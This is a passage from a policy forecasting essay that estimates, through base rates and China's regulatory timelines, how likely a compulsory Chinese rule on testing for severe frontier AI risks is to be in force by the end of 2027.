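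Given those two figures, an overall forecast of 20% implies about a one-in-three chance that the law reaches the submission list, which is already generous for a bill without a drafter.

### Compulsory tests for severe frontier risks by the end of 2027

The second forecast is that a public, binding national rule requiring developers to test for at least one severe frontier risk will be in force on 31 December 2027. A mandatory standard counts, but recommended standards, company pledges and private instructions don't. A rule that only requires testing whether hackers can break into the model doesn't count either.

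China is still some way from such a rule. In an interview summarised in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Zhang Linghan, the law professor who led one of the scholars' drafts, said that Chinese frontier regulation does not require regular adversarial testing and relies mostly on researchers to behave ethically and report problems promptly to the government. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, invites companies to register for its tests. In July 2025 it published risk ratings for 15 models from three Chinese developers and rated two as high-risk, but ChinAI found that most of the results CAICT reports are anonymous. Before making tests compulsory, a regulator would have to decide what should happen when a product already on sale fails one.

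Time is also short. The CAC's five main AI rules took between 126 and 352 days to go from published draft to entry into force, with a median of 200. At the median pace, a draft would have to appear by mid-June 2027 to take effect by the end of that year. The AI law is unlikely to help, because even a bill submitted early in the year might not pass in time. The high-risk categories that AI Safety in China lists from the Nanjing draft also do not include loss of control or weapons.

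Choosing a base rate is harder here because the action has never happened. Five signals have failed at level 4, so Laplace's rule gives the next one a 14% chance of succeeding. Starting instead with a 50% chance that such signals never work lowers this to 2%. A third method is to count draft rules instead of signals. The CAC has published about one draft AI rule a year, and none of the five required these tests, so Laplace's rule gives the next draft a 14% chance of requiring them. Only half a year is left, which at that pace halves the chance to about 7%.

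The 14% estimate is too high because Laplace's rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to only five real cases, all of them failures. The 7% estimate is based on the assumption that all AI rules are equally likely to include a weapons test, but the CAC has mostly written rules about popular products. A base rate of 3% partly adjusts for both problems.

| Base rate | Where it comes from | No adjustment | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 3 |
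|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Five failed signals, with even odds that they never work | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| 3% | A judgement between the other figures | 3% | 4% | 8% |
| 7% | One draft rule a year, none so far with such tests | 7% | 10% | 18% |
| 14% | Five failed signals, Laplace's rule alone | 14% | 20% | 33% |

The evidence from 2026 justifies a modest upward adjustment. In August, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that Concordia's risk indices for frontier models had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. A month later, it reported that China's AI regulator had highlighted loss of control and biological risks. However, TC260 did not make either risk a separate priority for 2026. Researchers everywhere are also still learning how to measure such risks, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned when it highlighted the second Framework's call for an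 "AI safety assessment system". A ratio of 1.5 gives a forecast of 4%.

A serious incident, particularly one involving a Chinese model, could change this quickly. The fastest precedent is the generative AI rule, which took effect 258 days after ChatGPT's release. At that speed, a rule would be in force by the end of 2027 only if the incident happened by about mid-April.

If there is no incident, the places to watch for a testing requirement are the CAC's drafts, the list of mandatory standards and the State Council's planned revision of the regulation on internet information services. If none of them contains one by 27 August 2027, a new rule would have to move faster than any of the CAC's five rules did, and the forecast should fall below 1%.
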